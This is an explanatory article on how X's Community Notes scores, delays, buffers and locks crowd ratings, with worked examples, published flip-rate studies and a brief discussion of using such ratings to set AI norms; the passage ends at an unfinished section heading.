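# Locking and re-scoring rules for crowd ratings that never close, and their use for AI norms

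## Why does a crowd rating change after it has been published?

Community Notes is a programme on the social network X, formerly Twitter, in which volunteers write short notes adding context to posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate how helpful each note is. It launched in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for a limited group of users in the United States, and X publishes both the scoring code and the ratings. X says it shows a note to the public once enough contributors "from different points of view" have rated it helpful. TikTok has copied the idea with Footnotes, and Meta with its own *Community Notes*, which also requires agreement between people who disagreed in their past ratings. On X the rating never closes, so a published note can disappear and later return.

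*From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that contributors need an account that has been active for six months, a verified phone number and a clean record under X's rules. Newcomers can only rate notes. They earn the right to write them by collecting points, which they gain when their rating matches the status the note ends up with and lose when it does not. People outside the programme can request a note on a post, and if enough of them do, X alerts its most successful note writers. The collection in *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) includes a post claiming that mRNA vaccines permanently fuse into human DNA. A contributor's explanation of why that is misleading appears below the post, under the words "Readers added context".

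Every note starts as Needs More Ratings, and only contributors can see it. If the ratings show broad enough agreement that it helps, it becomes Helpful and appears under the post for all users. If they show agreement that it does not help, it becomes Not Helpful, and X collapses it so that a contributor has to click to read it. The full names of these two statuses are Currently Rated Helpful and Currently Rated Not Helpful, because either can change. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, count more than 2.2 million notes, about 1.3 million raters and some 184 million ratings up to December 2025. Most notes never leave Needs More Ratings. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, examined 437,396 notes and found that 43,782, or one in ten, became Helpful.

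### The score behind the status

In the pilot, a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". Any large, like-minded group could push a note past that threshold, and contributors did tend to favour notes from their own political side. X replaced the rule with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between raters who usually disagree. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the engineers and researchers who built the algorithm, reports a test of the two methods on a survey of Twitter users. Democrats found the notes picked by the new method about three percentage points more helpful than those picked by the old one, and Republicans about ten.

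The algorithm predicts the rating that each person *u* will give each note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

According to the explainer *Community Notes by X*, the algorithm counts "not helpful" as 0, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "helpful" as 1. The term μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is the leniency of one rater, which is high for someone who likes nearly everything. The term f_u is that rater's viewpoint, a single number that the algorithm infers from the person's past ratings, and f_n is the note's position on the same axis. The product f_u × f_n is positive when rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note's helpfulness score is i_n, the note intercept, which measures how much better or worse people rate the note than their leniency and viewpoints would predict.

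Wojcik and colleagues had no information about their raters' politics and derived the viewpoint axis from the ratings alone. They used one dimension because adding a second barely improved predictions on ratings held back for testing (the typical error fell from 0.076 to 0.073).

Many different combinations of these numbers would reproduce the same ratings, so the method needs a way to choose among them. It looks for the combination that minimises the squared error of the predictions plus a penalty on large values:

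(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²), summed over all ratings

The penalty on the intercepts, 0.15, is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms. The model therefore incurs a smaller penalty by attributing a run of good ratings to the note's appeal to one side, f_n, than to its quality, i_n. This fails only when the raters sit at both ends of the viewpoint axis, because no single value of f_n can explain good ratings from people with opposite viewpoints. The model then has to raise i_n. Wojcik and colleagues chose the higher intercept penalty because they thought it worse to show a poor note than to miss a good one.

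A note becomes Helpful if i_n is at least 0.40 and Not Helpful if it is −0.08 or less. A note with a value in between stays at Needs More Ratings.

### Two groups of raters

In this example, two groups, A and B, have viewpoints of +1 and −1, and their general tendency and leniency add up to 0.40. A "helpful" rating is then 0.60 above the model's prediction for a neutral note, and a "not helpful" rating is 0.40 below it. If the raters' own numbers stay fixed and the penalties apply once per rating, the scores are as follows.

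| Ratings received | Share "helpful" | i_n | f_n | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from A and 5 from B, all "helpful" | 100% | 0.52 | 0.00 | Helpful |
| 10 from A, all "helpful"; none from B | 100% | 0.10 | 0.49 | Needs More Ratings |
| 5 from A "helpful"; 5 from B "not helpful" | 50% | 0.09 | 0.49 | Needs More Ratings |

In the middle row, all ten raters liked the note, and the old 84% rule would have published it. The bridging algorithm divides the surplus of 0.60 between i_n and f_n. Because the penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, the algorithm puts five times as much into f_n as into i_n. If both penalties were 0.03, it would split the surplus equally and i_n would be 0.30. With the actual penalties, group A alone could lift a note to the 0.40 threshold only if its ratings were about 2.5 above the baseline, and the scale stops at 1. The barrier is lower when the raters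 are less extreme. If group A's viewpoint were +0.5, its ten votes would give an i_n of 0.25, which is still below the threshold.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* likewise points out that many "helpful" votes do not give a real note a high score if the voters' leanings predict those votes.

 The share of notes that clear the bar has been falling, on the whole, since May 2024, according to the same 2025 paper.

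### Four reasons a score moves

X recomputes these numbers as ratings arrive (rolling re-scoring). Flips, or changes of status after a verdict, are common. Three in ten of the displayed notes that Chuai and colleagues followed later lost their Helpful status. Four different things can cause a flip.

Sometimes a verdict changes because it was based on too few ratings. In the pilot data the median note had four ratings and the median rater had given eight, and Wojcik and colleagues call estimates from such sparse data noisy and under-determined. They required at least five ratings per note and ten per rater, but five is still few. In the example above, five "helpful" ratings, three from A and two from B, give a score of 0.52. Changing one of B's ratings to "not helpful" lowers the score to 0.30. With fifty ratings in the same proportions, the same single change lowers it only to 0.50. Such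 a change corrects a verdict that was published too soon, so the remedy is to wait before publishing. Locking the verdict straight after the fifth rating would preserve the mistake.

A rating may also change because different people rate the note later. Early raters are not a random sample, because followers of a post's author are much more likely to write and rate notes on it, as Wojcik and colleagues found. X deliberately brings in other raters through a Community Notes tab, where the *Needs Your Help ranking* shows notes to contributors with a range of perspectives. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings also jumps once a note is published. Raters whose past ratings resemble the note writer's become more supportive, while those with opposite records become more hostile.

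The bridging algorithm should correct for some of this, and in the worked example it does. Eight "helpful" ratings from A and two from B still give 0.49, against 0.52 for an even split. It works less well when later raters on one side differ from earlier raters on the same side. Suppose three raters from each group like a note, so it scores 0.52 and X displays it. Then two more raters from A like it and four more from B do not. Two thirds of all ratings are still "helpful", but the score falls to 0.27 and the note disappears. The viewpoint terms correct for which side a rater is on, but not for which members of that side rated the note.

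Some people rate a note because they were asked to. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note on a post in which the account Shadow of Ezra falsely claimed that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin B shots. The note became Helpful in about three hours. The account then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and after about a day it was back at Needs More Ratings. The timing does not prove that the subscribers caused the change, but researchers at the Tow Center, a journalism institute, found at least twenty more such appeals from that channel and one other.

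A few raters can affect the status of many notes without any campaign. Nudo and colleagues deleted the ratings of the ten most active of 1.3 million raters and ran X's published code on the whole remaining record. Of 152,565 Helpful notes, 4,587 (3%) lost their status. The experiment switched off the lock that normally protects older notes, so the live system would have lost fewer. It also re-estimated every other rater and note, so some of the losses come from the refit and not directly from the missing votes. Simulations also support this. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that the algorithm suppresses a substantial share of notes that really are helpful.

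Refitting the model can change a note's status even if the note has received no new ratings. Each run estimates μ, every rater's leniency and viewpoint, and every note's two numbers together. A person who rates fifty notes on other subjects this week may be assigned a new viewpoint, which changes the effect of their old ratings. In the worked example, if raters everywhere grew more generous and the baseline rose from 0.40 to 0.55, the note that all ten raters liked would fall from 0.52 to 0.39 and lose its status. The 2022 method can also change a note's rating by filtering raters. After a first fit, it drops every rater whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with note writers who have a poor record, and then fits the model again. Those filters removed roughly half of all raters and ratings. When a rater falls below the 66% threshold, their past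 ratings are dropped too.

A rating can also change because X changes the scoring code. *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the public documentation dated 1 March 2025, records new thresholds for sorting notes into topics and an additional scoring rule for the Not Helpful status. The same document describes a stricter standard for notes that attract "Incorrect" ratings from people who would not normally give them. In November 2025 X began to pilot a new way of aggregating scores in response to complaints about slowness, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025). A score of 0.40 was the condition in 2022 and is now one of several, so two notes with identical ratings can receive different statuses if they were scored under different versions.

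The remaining cause is that the world has changed. A note may correctly state that a court has not ruled, and the court rules the next morning. A health agency may withdraw the guidance that a note cites. People may also change their minds about what counts as fair or relevant context, even without new facts. The old verdict is then out of date, and raters are right to mark the note down. This is seldom clear from ratings alone. But X lets raters tick reasons, including that a note misses key points, and a sudden run of that reason from both sides would hint that the note had become outdated.

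A note's helpfulness score can change because it was first based on few ratings, because different people are now rating, or because the model was refitted. In these cases the note and its subject have not changed, which is a reason to keep the verdict. Only a real change in facts or opinion is a reason to change it. All of these causes can look the same in the data, such as a score that falls from 0.45 to 0.35. X's current safeguards are a short display delay, a small buffer between the score at which a note gains a status and the score at which it loses it, and a lock after two weeks. These safeguards use only scores and dates, and none of them records why a score fell.

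### Rolling input and norms for AI systems

Most public consultations end, so their results don't change after publication. In April 2022, for example, Wojcik and colleagues tested their algorithm by surveying a stratified random sample of Twitter users. They collected 15,935 responses, closed the survey, and reported that 64% of respondents found the selected notes helpful. That figure may become outdated, but it will not change. The researchers also chose whom to ask, whereas raters on Community Notes choose themselves. The drawback of one-off input is that nobody learns of a change in facts or opinion until somebody pays for another round. Rolling input picks up such a change at once, but it is also affected by who happens to rate that week and which version of the code is running.

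The choice also matters outside fact-checking because crowd ratings could set norms for AI systems, meaning rules about how they should behave. For example, a norm could determine whether a chatbot asked about abortion gives its own view, lays out the main positions or declines to answer. A developer could let the public propose and rate norms, score them with a bridging algorithm and adopt those that people with opposing views accept. If the developer re-scored the norms continually, the chatbot might lay out the positions on Monday and decline to answer on Thursday because a few hundred more people had rated them.

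Locking an AI norm is a bigger step than locking a note on X. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an estimate that a note takes 15 hours on average to appear, by which time the post has typically reached 80% of its audience. A wrong verdict locked two weeks later does little further harm, since hardly anyone is still reading the post. A norm applies to as many conversations in its second year as in its first week, so a mistaken one does damage for as long as it stands. If norms for an AI system came from ratings that never close, what should stop them from oscillating without making them permanent?

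## How does Community Notes keep a status from changing back and forth?

X limits changes to a note's status in three ways. When a note's score first reaches the Helpful threshold, X waits between 30 minutes and three hours before showing the note to the public, a period called the display delay. X then takes the note down only if its score falls a little below the threshold, by a margin called the buffer. When the note is two weeks old, X locks its status, with some exceptions, so later ratings don't change it.

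The table shows how these rules apply to an invented note. The raters come from the same two groups as in the earlier examples, and each group gives half of the ratings.

| Age of the note | Ratings | Of which "helpful" | Score | What X does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 | 8 | 0.522 | Keeps it at Needs More Ratings and starts the delay |
| 5 hours | 20 | 18 | 0.435 | Shows it as Helpful |
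| 2 days | 100 | 85 | 0.391 | Goes on showing it, because of the buffer |
| 3 days | 120 | 101 | 0.384 | Takes it down |
| 7 days | 200 | 173 | 0.404 | Shows it again |
| 14 days | 200 | 173 | 0.404 | Locks it as Helpful |
| 5 weeks | 400 | 320 | 0.348 | Goes on showing it, because of the lock |

Without the delay, X would have published this note based on eight ratings. Without the buffer, X would have taken it down a day sooner, and without the lock, X would have removed it by the fifth week. The note still changed status twice after it first appeared, on day three and day seven.

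X keeps its guide in the same public repository as its scoring code and edits it there first, so each change of wording leaves a dated record. X rewrote the delay rule in three edits in March 2025.

### When X recomputes the scores

No note has a fixed date for review. The scoring code has two programs, prescoring and final scoring, and X runs each "as often as possible" on the newest data, according to the *Open-source code* page of its guide. The time between two scores therefore depends on how quickly the programs can run.

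According to Xing and colleagues, prescoring produces estimates for the raters and keeps the 2022 method's minimum numbers of ratings and its filter against raters with a poor record. Final scoring loads those results, applies the same minimum numbers to the latest ratings and refits the main models. It then adds made-up ratings and refits again to see how far each note's score could move, which gives an upper and a lower bound for the score. The last steps combine the results of X's models into a single status for each note and hold the status of notes older than two weeks.

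In this account, the code includes every note with five or more ratings in the calculation, regardless of the note's age or whether anyone has rated it since the last run. X needs the old notes anyway, because it uses the ratings on them to learn about the raters. If someone rated two hundred notes last year and three this week, X estimates their viewpoint mostly from last year's ratings.

The 2022 version of the algorithm marked a note Not Helpful at a score of −0.08. In the version that Xing and colleagues ran, a note becomes Not Helpful if its score is below −0.05 − 0.8 × |f_n|, where f_n is the note's position on the viewpoint axis, or if the upper bound of its score is below −0.04. The first limit is −0.05 for a neutral note and −0.44 for the one-sided note in the earlier example, whose f_n is 0.49. A note that appeals to one side therefore needs a far worse score before X marks it Not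 Helpful, and a few hostile ratings are less likely to push it in and out of that status.

Anyone with a large enough computer can check the results. Xing and colleagues reran the whole algorithm on a 64-core processor with 500 gigabytes of memory. To match X's output exactly, a user must run prescoring on data one hour older than the final scoring data, although X says the gap makes very little difference in practice.

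Running the scoring code often makes good notes appear sooner, but it also gives a note near the threshold more chances to cross it. If X applied only the 0.40 threshold, a note whose score drifted between 0.395 and 0.405 could appear and disappear several times a day.

### The display delay

Before 3 March 2025, X delayed only the notes that a statistical model predicted would lose their Helpful status, and it delayed them for 30 minutes. Since then, every note that reaches the Helpful standard has waited at least 30 minutes, and a note that the model predicts will lose that status can wait up to 180 minutes. X says the wait "helps reduce notes briefly showing and then returning to Needs More Rating status". During the wait, X shows the note as a preview so that it keeps collecting ratings.

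When the wait ends, X shows the note only if it meets the Helpful standard again on the larger set of ratings. Otherwise, the note stays at Needs More Ratings. The statistical model can only delay the final status, which the bridging algorithm always determines. Since 18 March 2025, X has also released a note early once the model predicts that it will stay Helpful, provided that the 30 minutes have passed. The invented note in the table qualified at two hours and appeared at five, so it waited the full 180 minutes.

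A day earlier, on 17 March, X had added a separate wait for some notes on particular topics. X scores these notes with an additional model for their topic. If that model has too few ratings for a confident result, X allows more time for ratings to come in.

#### How the model predicts a flip

The model is a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up the facts about a note, each multiplied by a weight, and converts the total *s* into a probability between 0 and 1:

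probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

X sets the model's weights by training it on every note that ever met the Helpful standard, including those that later lost the status. X leaves out notes that never qualified, which makes sense because the model only predicts whether a note that has just qualified will keep the status.

The model's inputs include the proportion of raters who ticked each reason, such as good sources or missing key points, and how widely the viewpoints of the "helpful" raters vary. X also sorts the raters into three groups by viewpoint (above 0.3, between −0.3 and 0.3, and below −0.3) and counts how many in each group chose "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful". This gives the model nine counts, while the bridging algorithm produces one score.

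Counts by viewpoint can distinguish notes that have nearly the same score. Two notes from the earlier examples each have ten "helpful" ratings. One has five from each group and scores 0.52, and the other has eight from group A and two from group B and scores 0.49, so both pass easily. If one rater from group B changes to "not helpful", the first note falls to 0.43 and keeps its status, but the second falls to 0.29 and loses it, because its score depended on only two raters from group B.

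The edit of 18 March added two more kinds of information. The first is burstiness, meaning whether the ratings arrived in sudden clusters. X does not explain this choice in its guide, but an appeal for votes on another platform or a post suddenly going viral would produce such a cluster. The second is the ratings of peer notes, X's term for other notes on the same post. Raters often react to the post as much as to the note, so if they have marked several notes on a post as "Note Not Needed", they will probably treat the next one the same way. X counts peer notes that call the post misleading separately from those that defend it, because a rating means something different in each case.

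X also divides the measurements into ranges and combines them, so the weight of a large number of "helpful" ratings from one side can depend on whether the other side has also rated the note. A plain weighted sum could not represent that.

#### What the 60% limit means

The model estimates the probability that a note's status will flip, and X extends the wait if that probability is above a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more of the notes that will flip, but it also delays more of the good ones. X sets the cut-off so that the model delays no more than 60% of the notes that ultimately settle as Helpful. Before 3 March 2025, the limit was 25%.

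Out of every 100 notes that end up Helpful, the 60% limit lets the model hold back up to 60 that would have been safe to publish. A model that held back 60% of all notes at random would also meet the limit, because the limit does not determine how many notes the model catches whose status later flips. That number would show whether the delay works.

With the 180-minute limit, good notes would be delayed by at most two hours on average if 60% of them waited the full time and the rest waited 30 minutes. The corresponding figure under the old rule was seven and a half minutes. The real average should be below two hours because X now releases notes early. X accepted a much longer wait for notes that deserve to appear so that fewer notes would appear and then vanish. Two hours is a modest addition for a note that takes 15 hours to appear, the average that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, but a full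 180-minute wait doubles the time for a note that is ready after three hours.

#### Flips that come later

The delay lasts at most three hours, so it cannot catch problems that appear later. The note on the Jacqueline Kennedy post that Columbia Journalism Review describes lost its status after about a day, long after any delay would have ended. The preview helps with notes that have too few ratings, but it cannot fully reproduce the surge of new raters that follows publication.

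The delay also hides some instability from readers. If a note's score reaches 0.45 and falls to 0.36 before the wait is over, the public never sees a verdict that is later reversed. A fall in visible flips after March 2025 would therefore be partly an effect of the delay, and could happen even if the ratings had become no steadier.

### The buffer

A note that becomes Helpful at a score of 0.40 keeps that status until its score falls below 0.39. X requires a score of 0.50 for some notes, and those lose the status below 0.49. X calls this rule inertia. Thermostats work the same way, switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one so that the boiler does not start and stop every minute.

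The protection a note gets from a gap of 0.01 depends on how many ratings the note has. The next table again uses the two groups, with half of the ratings from each, and starts from a score of 0.40.

| Ratings | Fall in the score if one rater switches from "helpful" to "not helpful" | Switches before the note loses its status |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.087 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 12 |

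When a note has ten ratings, one rater changing their mind moves its score by almost nine times the width of the buffer, so the buffer makes no difference. The buffer can absorb one such change at 100 ratings and eleven at 1,000. A new note therefore depends on the display delay to keep its status stable until it has enough ratings for the buffer to help.

The buffer works better against small score changes from refitting the model. In these examples, a rise in the raters' baseline from 0.40 to 0.41 would lower every note's score by about 0.009. A Helpful note with a score of exactly 0.40 would keep its status after that change, but not after a rise in the baseline to 0.42, which would lower its score to about 0.383.

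A wider buffer would prevent more flips, but it would also make a note's status depend more on its history. If two notes both score 0.395 today, X shows the one that reached 0.41 last week but not the one that has never reached 0.40. With a gap of 0.01, this affects few notes and is easy to defend. If the lower limit were 0.30, X would keep showing many notes that it would not show if they had never reached 0.40.

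### The two-week lock

*Community Notes: Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025) summarises X's guide as saying that a note's status no longer changes after two weeks, regardless of further votes. People can still rate the note, and their ratings help X to estimate the raters, but they don't affect whether X shows the note.

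The two weeks before a note's status locks run from the note's creation, not from when it became Helpful. Xing and colleagues describe the final scoring step as holding the status of notes "older than two weeks". A note that becomes Helpful on its first day is therefore in public view for almost two weeks before the lock, and its critics can rate it during that time. A note that becomes Helpful on day 13 has only one day. Both notes then have the same locked status, although the second has had much less testing.

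The lock was in force by December 2023. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2023), which displays X's public data, includes a contributor's note that quotes the guide: "Statuses are locked after 2 weeks." Another contributor quoted the same sentence in February 2024 to argue that a post about vanishing notes needed no correction (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note Rating*, 2024).

X's data include a status history for every note. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024) reproduces some of the fields: the time the contributor created the note, and its first verdict, most recent verdict and current status, each with a time. A reader can use these times to check whether the status last changed within the note's first two weeks, but not how many times it changed. A note that lost Helpful status and regained it once has the same first, latest and current status as one that did so five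 times. To see every change, a researcher has to compare the files that X publishes from day to day.

#### Notes still at Needs More Ratings

The lock applies to Needs More Ratings as well as to Helpful and Not Helpful. Stewart and colleagues describe it as covering a note's status in general, and they relied on this when they collected their data. They waited until July 2025 to analyse 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025, so that even the latest notes would have had time to lock. They then compared how often notes in different languages ended up with each status. That comparison would make little sense if notes with the status Needs More Ratings could still become Helpful.

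Most notes never leave the Needs More Ratings status, so the public has never seen most locked notes. Contributors have two weeks to reach agreement on a note. After that, the status name is misleading, because the note cannot appear however good its later ratings are.

#### Which notes stay open

Community Notes locks a note's status after two weeks, unless the status came from the ExpansionPlus model or the topic model. X uses different models for different places and subjects. Stewart and colleagues list a Core model for countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States, and two models, Expansion and ExpansionPlus, for places where it launched recently. A Group model serves communities that do not write in English, and the topic model applies a higher standard to a fixed set of subjects.

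Two notes of the same age and score can therefore differ in whether their status can still change. If the Core model decided one and the topic model decided the other, the first can no longer change, but the second can still disappear next month. Readers can't tell from a note which model decided its status.

A locked note may also lose its verdict for lack of reasons. X attaches two reasons to each verdict, drawn from those that raters ticked, and returns the note to Needs More Ratings if it cannot find two that fit. Xing and colleagues put this step after the one that holds old statuses, which, taken literally, would let it override a lock. They do not discuss whether the code applies the check to locked notes. Such a change would be rare in any case, since a note with hundreds of ratings seldom lacks two common reasons.

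#### Why X locks statuses

The best clue to why X locks notes is which ones it leaves unlocked. According to Stewart and colleagues, X is still developing the ExpansionPlus and topic models, and it leaves their notes open so that it can improve the rankings. X probably locks the Core model's notes for the opposite reason, so that it can change the scoring code without altering the status of every old note. X changes that code often. It edited the delay rule three times within sixteen days in March 2025 and followed with a scoring pilot in November. Without a lock, each change to the scoring itself could have added or removed notes on posts from years before.

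Saving computing power is a less convincing explanation for the lock. In the steps that Xing and colleagues describe, X refits the models before it holds the old statuses, so most of the computation is already done by then. The calculation is large, as the machine they needed shows, and X would save computing power if it stopped scoring old notes. But it cannot simply drop the old ratings, because it uses them to estimate each rater's viewpoint. A lock could spare X the final check on old notes, which is a small part of the computation.

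The lock also protects old notes from late campaigns, whether or not X intended this. If an influencer asks followers to vote down a note from last year, their ratings cannot remove it. Late ratings also cannot correct a note's status when raters from both sides support the change, because the lock depends on the note's age, not on why people are still rating.

### Meta's version

Meta uses the same two-week period as X but starts it later, when a note is published. According to the version of Meta's page dated 9 September 2026, a note may disappear and reappear during those two weeks as more ratings come in and the level of agreement changes. Its published status then locks. A note that needs 13 days to win agreement would therefore get two weeks of public scrutiny on Facebook before its status locks, but one day on X.

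Meta's contributors cannot change or withdraw a rating, so a note's score can move when new people rate it but not because earlier raters change their minds. A contributor's ratings count only after they have submitted ten. Ordinary users can "like" or "dislike" a published note, but this does not affect whether it stays up. Meta's page does not state a threshold, buffer or display delay. Meta says it is still working out how best to share information about the system's performance, so outsiders cannot rerun a verdict as Xing and colleagues did for X.

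Meta has also announced a condition for reopening a verdict. If the author of a post thinks its note is unhelpful or irrelevant, the author can fill in a form to request another review. Different contributors then review the note, which stays visible while they decide, and Meta takes it down if they agree that it is not helpful. Meta does not mention a deadline for the request or how the review interacts with the lock, so the review may be a way to remove a note after its two weeks are over.

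Only the author of the post, who usually has an interest in removing the note, can trigger the review, which can only leave the note up or take it down. Meta offers no equivalent request to someone who thinks a note wrongly disappeared in its first two weeks.

On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, locking fixes the outcome of a note's ratings, but the note can still disappear for other reasons. Its writer can delete it at any time. If the writer leaves the programme, Meta hides all their published notes, restores them if the writer returns within 30 days and otherwise deletes them permanently. Meta also removes notes that break its content rules.

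## How often do published notes lose their status, and why?

Estimates of the share of published notes that later lose their Helpful status range from about 20% to 30%, depending on the period and on what researchers count. Notes lose the status partly because publication changes the ratings they receive. Researchers have not established how many of these notes deserved to lose it.

### How many notes disappear

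Chuai and colleagues made the fullest count, using notes and ratings from the programme's public launch in late 2022 to July 2024. Of the 43,782 notes that X displayed, 13,202 (30.2%) later disappeared. The last displayed note dates from 17 days before the ratings data end, so every note had at least that long to lose its status. The lost notes had more ratings on average than the notes that stayed up (201 against 175).

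X can display more than one note on the same post over time, so the share lost is slightly smaller when counted by post. X had displayed at least one note on 35,265 posts, and on 9,828 of them (28%) no note lasted. On another 2,073 posts, one note disappeared and a different one stayed. These figures come from a single snapshot of X's data, which may omit notes and ratings that people later deleted. Chuai and colleagues do not say how they counted a note that disappeared and then came back.

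When published notes lose their status, they often do so within two days. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) covers 40,078 posts from March to June 2023 on which contributors had proposed notes. X displayed a note on 6,757 of them. On 5,366 of these, the note stayed Helpful for the next 48 hours, and on the remaining 20.6% the status changed at least once more in that time. The median change came 15.5 hours after the note first became Helpful.

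Slaughter and colleagues found that 93.4% of the views these posts received in the two days after publication came while a note was Helpful. The average noted post gained roughly a million views in that period, so the remaining 6.6% is about 67,000 views per post. For posts whose note lost its status, 65.9% of views came while a note was Helpful.

Those views matter because notes reduce the spread of a post. Slaughter and colleagues compared each noted post with a weighted average of similar posts that never received a Helpful note, and estimated that a note cut later reposts by 46.1% and later views by 13.5%. They counted a post as noted for the whole period even if its note disappeared after an hour, so the effect of a note that stays up is probably somewhat larger.

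A third count, by Bloomberg, covers a longer period. According to Social Media Today, it included 1.1 million notes in English, from the start of 2023 to February 2025. MediaPost's *Journalists Make Up 'Backbone' Of Community Notes On X* reports that Bloomberg found X removed 26% of the notes that raters had first found helpful.

#### Since the delay rule

All three counts end before March 2025, when X began to delay every note. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, covers notes from September 2025 to March 2026, when X also let AI accounts write notes. It does not give a flip rate, but its counts allow a rough estimate. Of the 72,394 notes that left Needs More Ratings at some point, 57,639 still had a verdict when the data ended. The other 14,755, or 20%, had returned to Needs More Ratings.

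That figure includes both Helpful and Not Helpful notes, but it puts an upper limit on the share of Helpful notes that lost their status. At the end of the period, 40,791 notes were Helpful. If all 14,755 lost verdicts had been Helpful, 55,546 notes would have held that status at some time and 27% of them would have lost it. The true share must be lower, since some of the lost verdicts were surely Not Helpful. The calculation leaves out notes that went straight from Helpful to Not Helpful, which should be rare because the score would have to fall from 0.40 to below zero.

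| Source | Period | What it counts | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slaughter and colleagues | March to June 2023 | Posts without a Helpful note at some time in the first 48 hours | 20.6% |
| Chuai and colleagues | Late 2022 to July 2024 | Displayed notes that later disappeared | 30.2% |
| Bloomberg, as reported by MediaPost | January 2023 to February 2025 | Published English notes that X later removed | 26% |
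| Purnell | September 2025 to March 2026 | Helpful notes that fell back to Needs More Ratings | At most about 27% |

The delay may have reduced flips a great deal or hardly at all, because a limit of 27% is compatible with both. Purnell's totals also need some caution, because the monthly figures add up to 471,594 notes but the study gives 423,915 for the whole period.

Among notes that reached a verdict, about 14% of those written by AI later lost it, compared with 21% of those written by people. Raters who marked a note as not helpful called it argumentative or biased in 21% of cases when an AI had written it and in 33% when a person had. A note's wording may therefore affect whether it keeps its verdict, although AI and human writers also choose different posts to write about.

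### Which notes disappear

Chuai and colleagues used a regression to compare the lost notes with the stable ones. Notes on political posts had 18% higher odds of disappearing than notes on other posts, and notes on health posts had 17% higher odds. The odds were 31% lower for notes on science posts and 20% lower for notes on posts about the economy. A note that would otherwise have a 30% chance of disappearing would have about a 34% chance if the post is political and 23% if it is about science. If partisan conflict were the main reason notes disappear, the difference would probably be larger.

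Notes on posts by verified accounts also had 22% higher odds of disappearing, and notes on posts by older accounts and accounts with more followers were more likely to disappear too. An account with a large following can bring many sympathetic raters to a note, with or without asking them. Popular accounts may also attract more raters of every kind.

Notes on posts by left-leaning authors disappeared more often than notes on posts by right-leaning authors. Chuai and colleagues estimated an author's leaning from the public figures the author follows. Left-leaning raters may defend their side more effectively, or notes on left-leaning posts may be weaker, but the regression cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

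### What happens to the ratings when X shows a note

To measure the effect of publication, Chuai and colleagues compared the ratings in the four hours before X first displayed a note with those in the four hours after, in steps of 15 minutes. This design, an interrupted time series, estimates the trend before an event and then checks for a sudden break. In simplified form, the model is:

rating activity = a_n + b₁T + b₂D + b₃(D × T)

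a_n is a constant for each note, so the model compares each note with itself. T is the number of quarter-hours since display and is negative before display. D is 0 before display and 1 afterwards. b₂ measures the jump at the moment of display, and b₃ measures any change in the trend after it.

The number of ratings jumped by 39.3% when notes went on display. The jump was 89.5% for notes that later disappeared and 17.3% for notes that stayed up. Ratings then grew by 3.6% every 15 minutes, at about the same rate in both groups.

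Display probably caused much of the jump. One problem for this design is that a post going viral would attract more raters even without a published note, but a growing audience would normally produce a gradual rise, not a sudden break. X also scored notes only once an hour in 2023, according to Slaughter and colleagues, so the exact moment of display depended partly on X's timetable.

To find out who these raters were, Chuai and colleagues used past ratings to estimate each rater's position, with 200 numbers where X's algorithm uses one, and compared it with the position of the note's writer. They classed a rater as similar if the distance between the two positions was smaller than the average distance between two people who gave the same note the same rating. They classed a rater as dissimilar if the distance was larger than the average between two people who gave the same note opposite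 ratings. Everyone in between was a general rater.

For each group, they measured the rating balance, the number of "helpful" ratings minus the number of "not helpful" ratings in a 15-minute period. The table shows how much this balance changed when notes went on display.

| Raters | Share of ratings | Change for notes that stayed | Change for notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the writer | 26.5% | +0.087 | +0.298 |
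| General | 65.6% | +0.070 | +0.287 |
| Dissimilar to the writer | 7.9% | −0.011 | −0.083 |
| All | 100% | +0.154 | +0.503 |

While on display, notes that later disappeared gained more support than notes that stayed. The bridging algorithm can still lower their scores, since one-sided support counts for little. The shift among hostile raters is also small. A drop of 0.083 per quarter-hour amounts to one extra net "not helpful" vote every three hours, while similar and general raters add about seven net "helpful" votes in the same time.

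The rating balance is an imperfect measure of opinion because it also depends on the number of ratings. Suppose a note receives one rating per quarter-hour and 80% of them are "helpful", which gives a balance of 0.6. If the number of ratings rises by 89.5% and the proportion stays the same, the balance rises by 0.54, close to the 0.503 that Chuai and colleagues found for notes that disappeared. The increase they found may therefore reflect a larger crowd with the same opinions.

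The same could be true of the dissimilar raters. If slightly more of them disliked the note than liked it before display, more ratings would make their balance more negative even if none of them changed their minds. If more of them liked it at first, the drop is a real change in the mix of opinions. A longer delay before publication would help if publication only speeds up votes that were coming anyway, but not if people become hostile because a note is public.

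The time series also covers only the first four hours. The median change in the study by Slaughter and colleagues came after 15.5 hours, so most of the votes that made notes lose their status probably came after the period when Chuai and colleagues measured the shift.

### Do notes disappear because of polarised rating?

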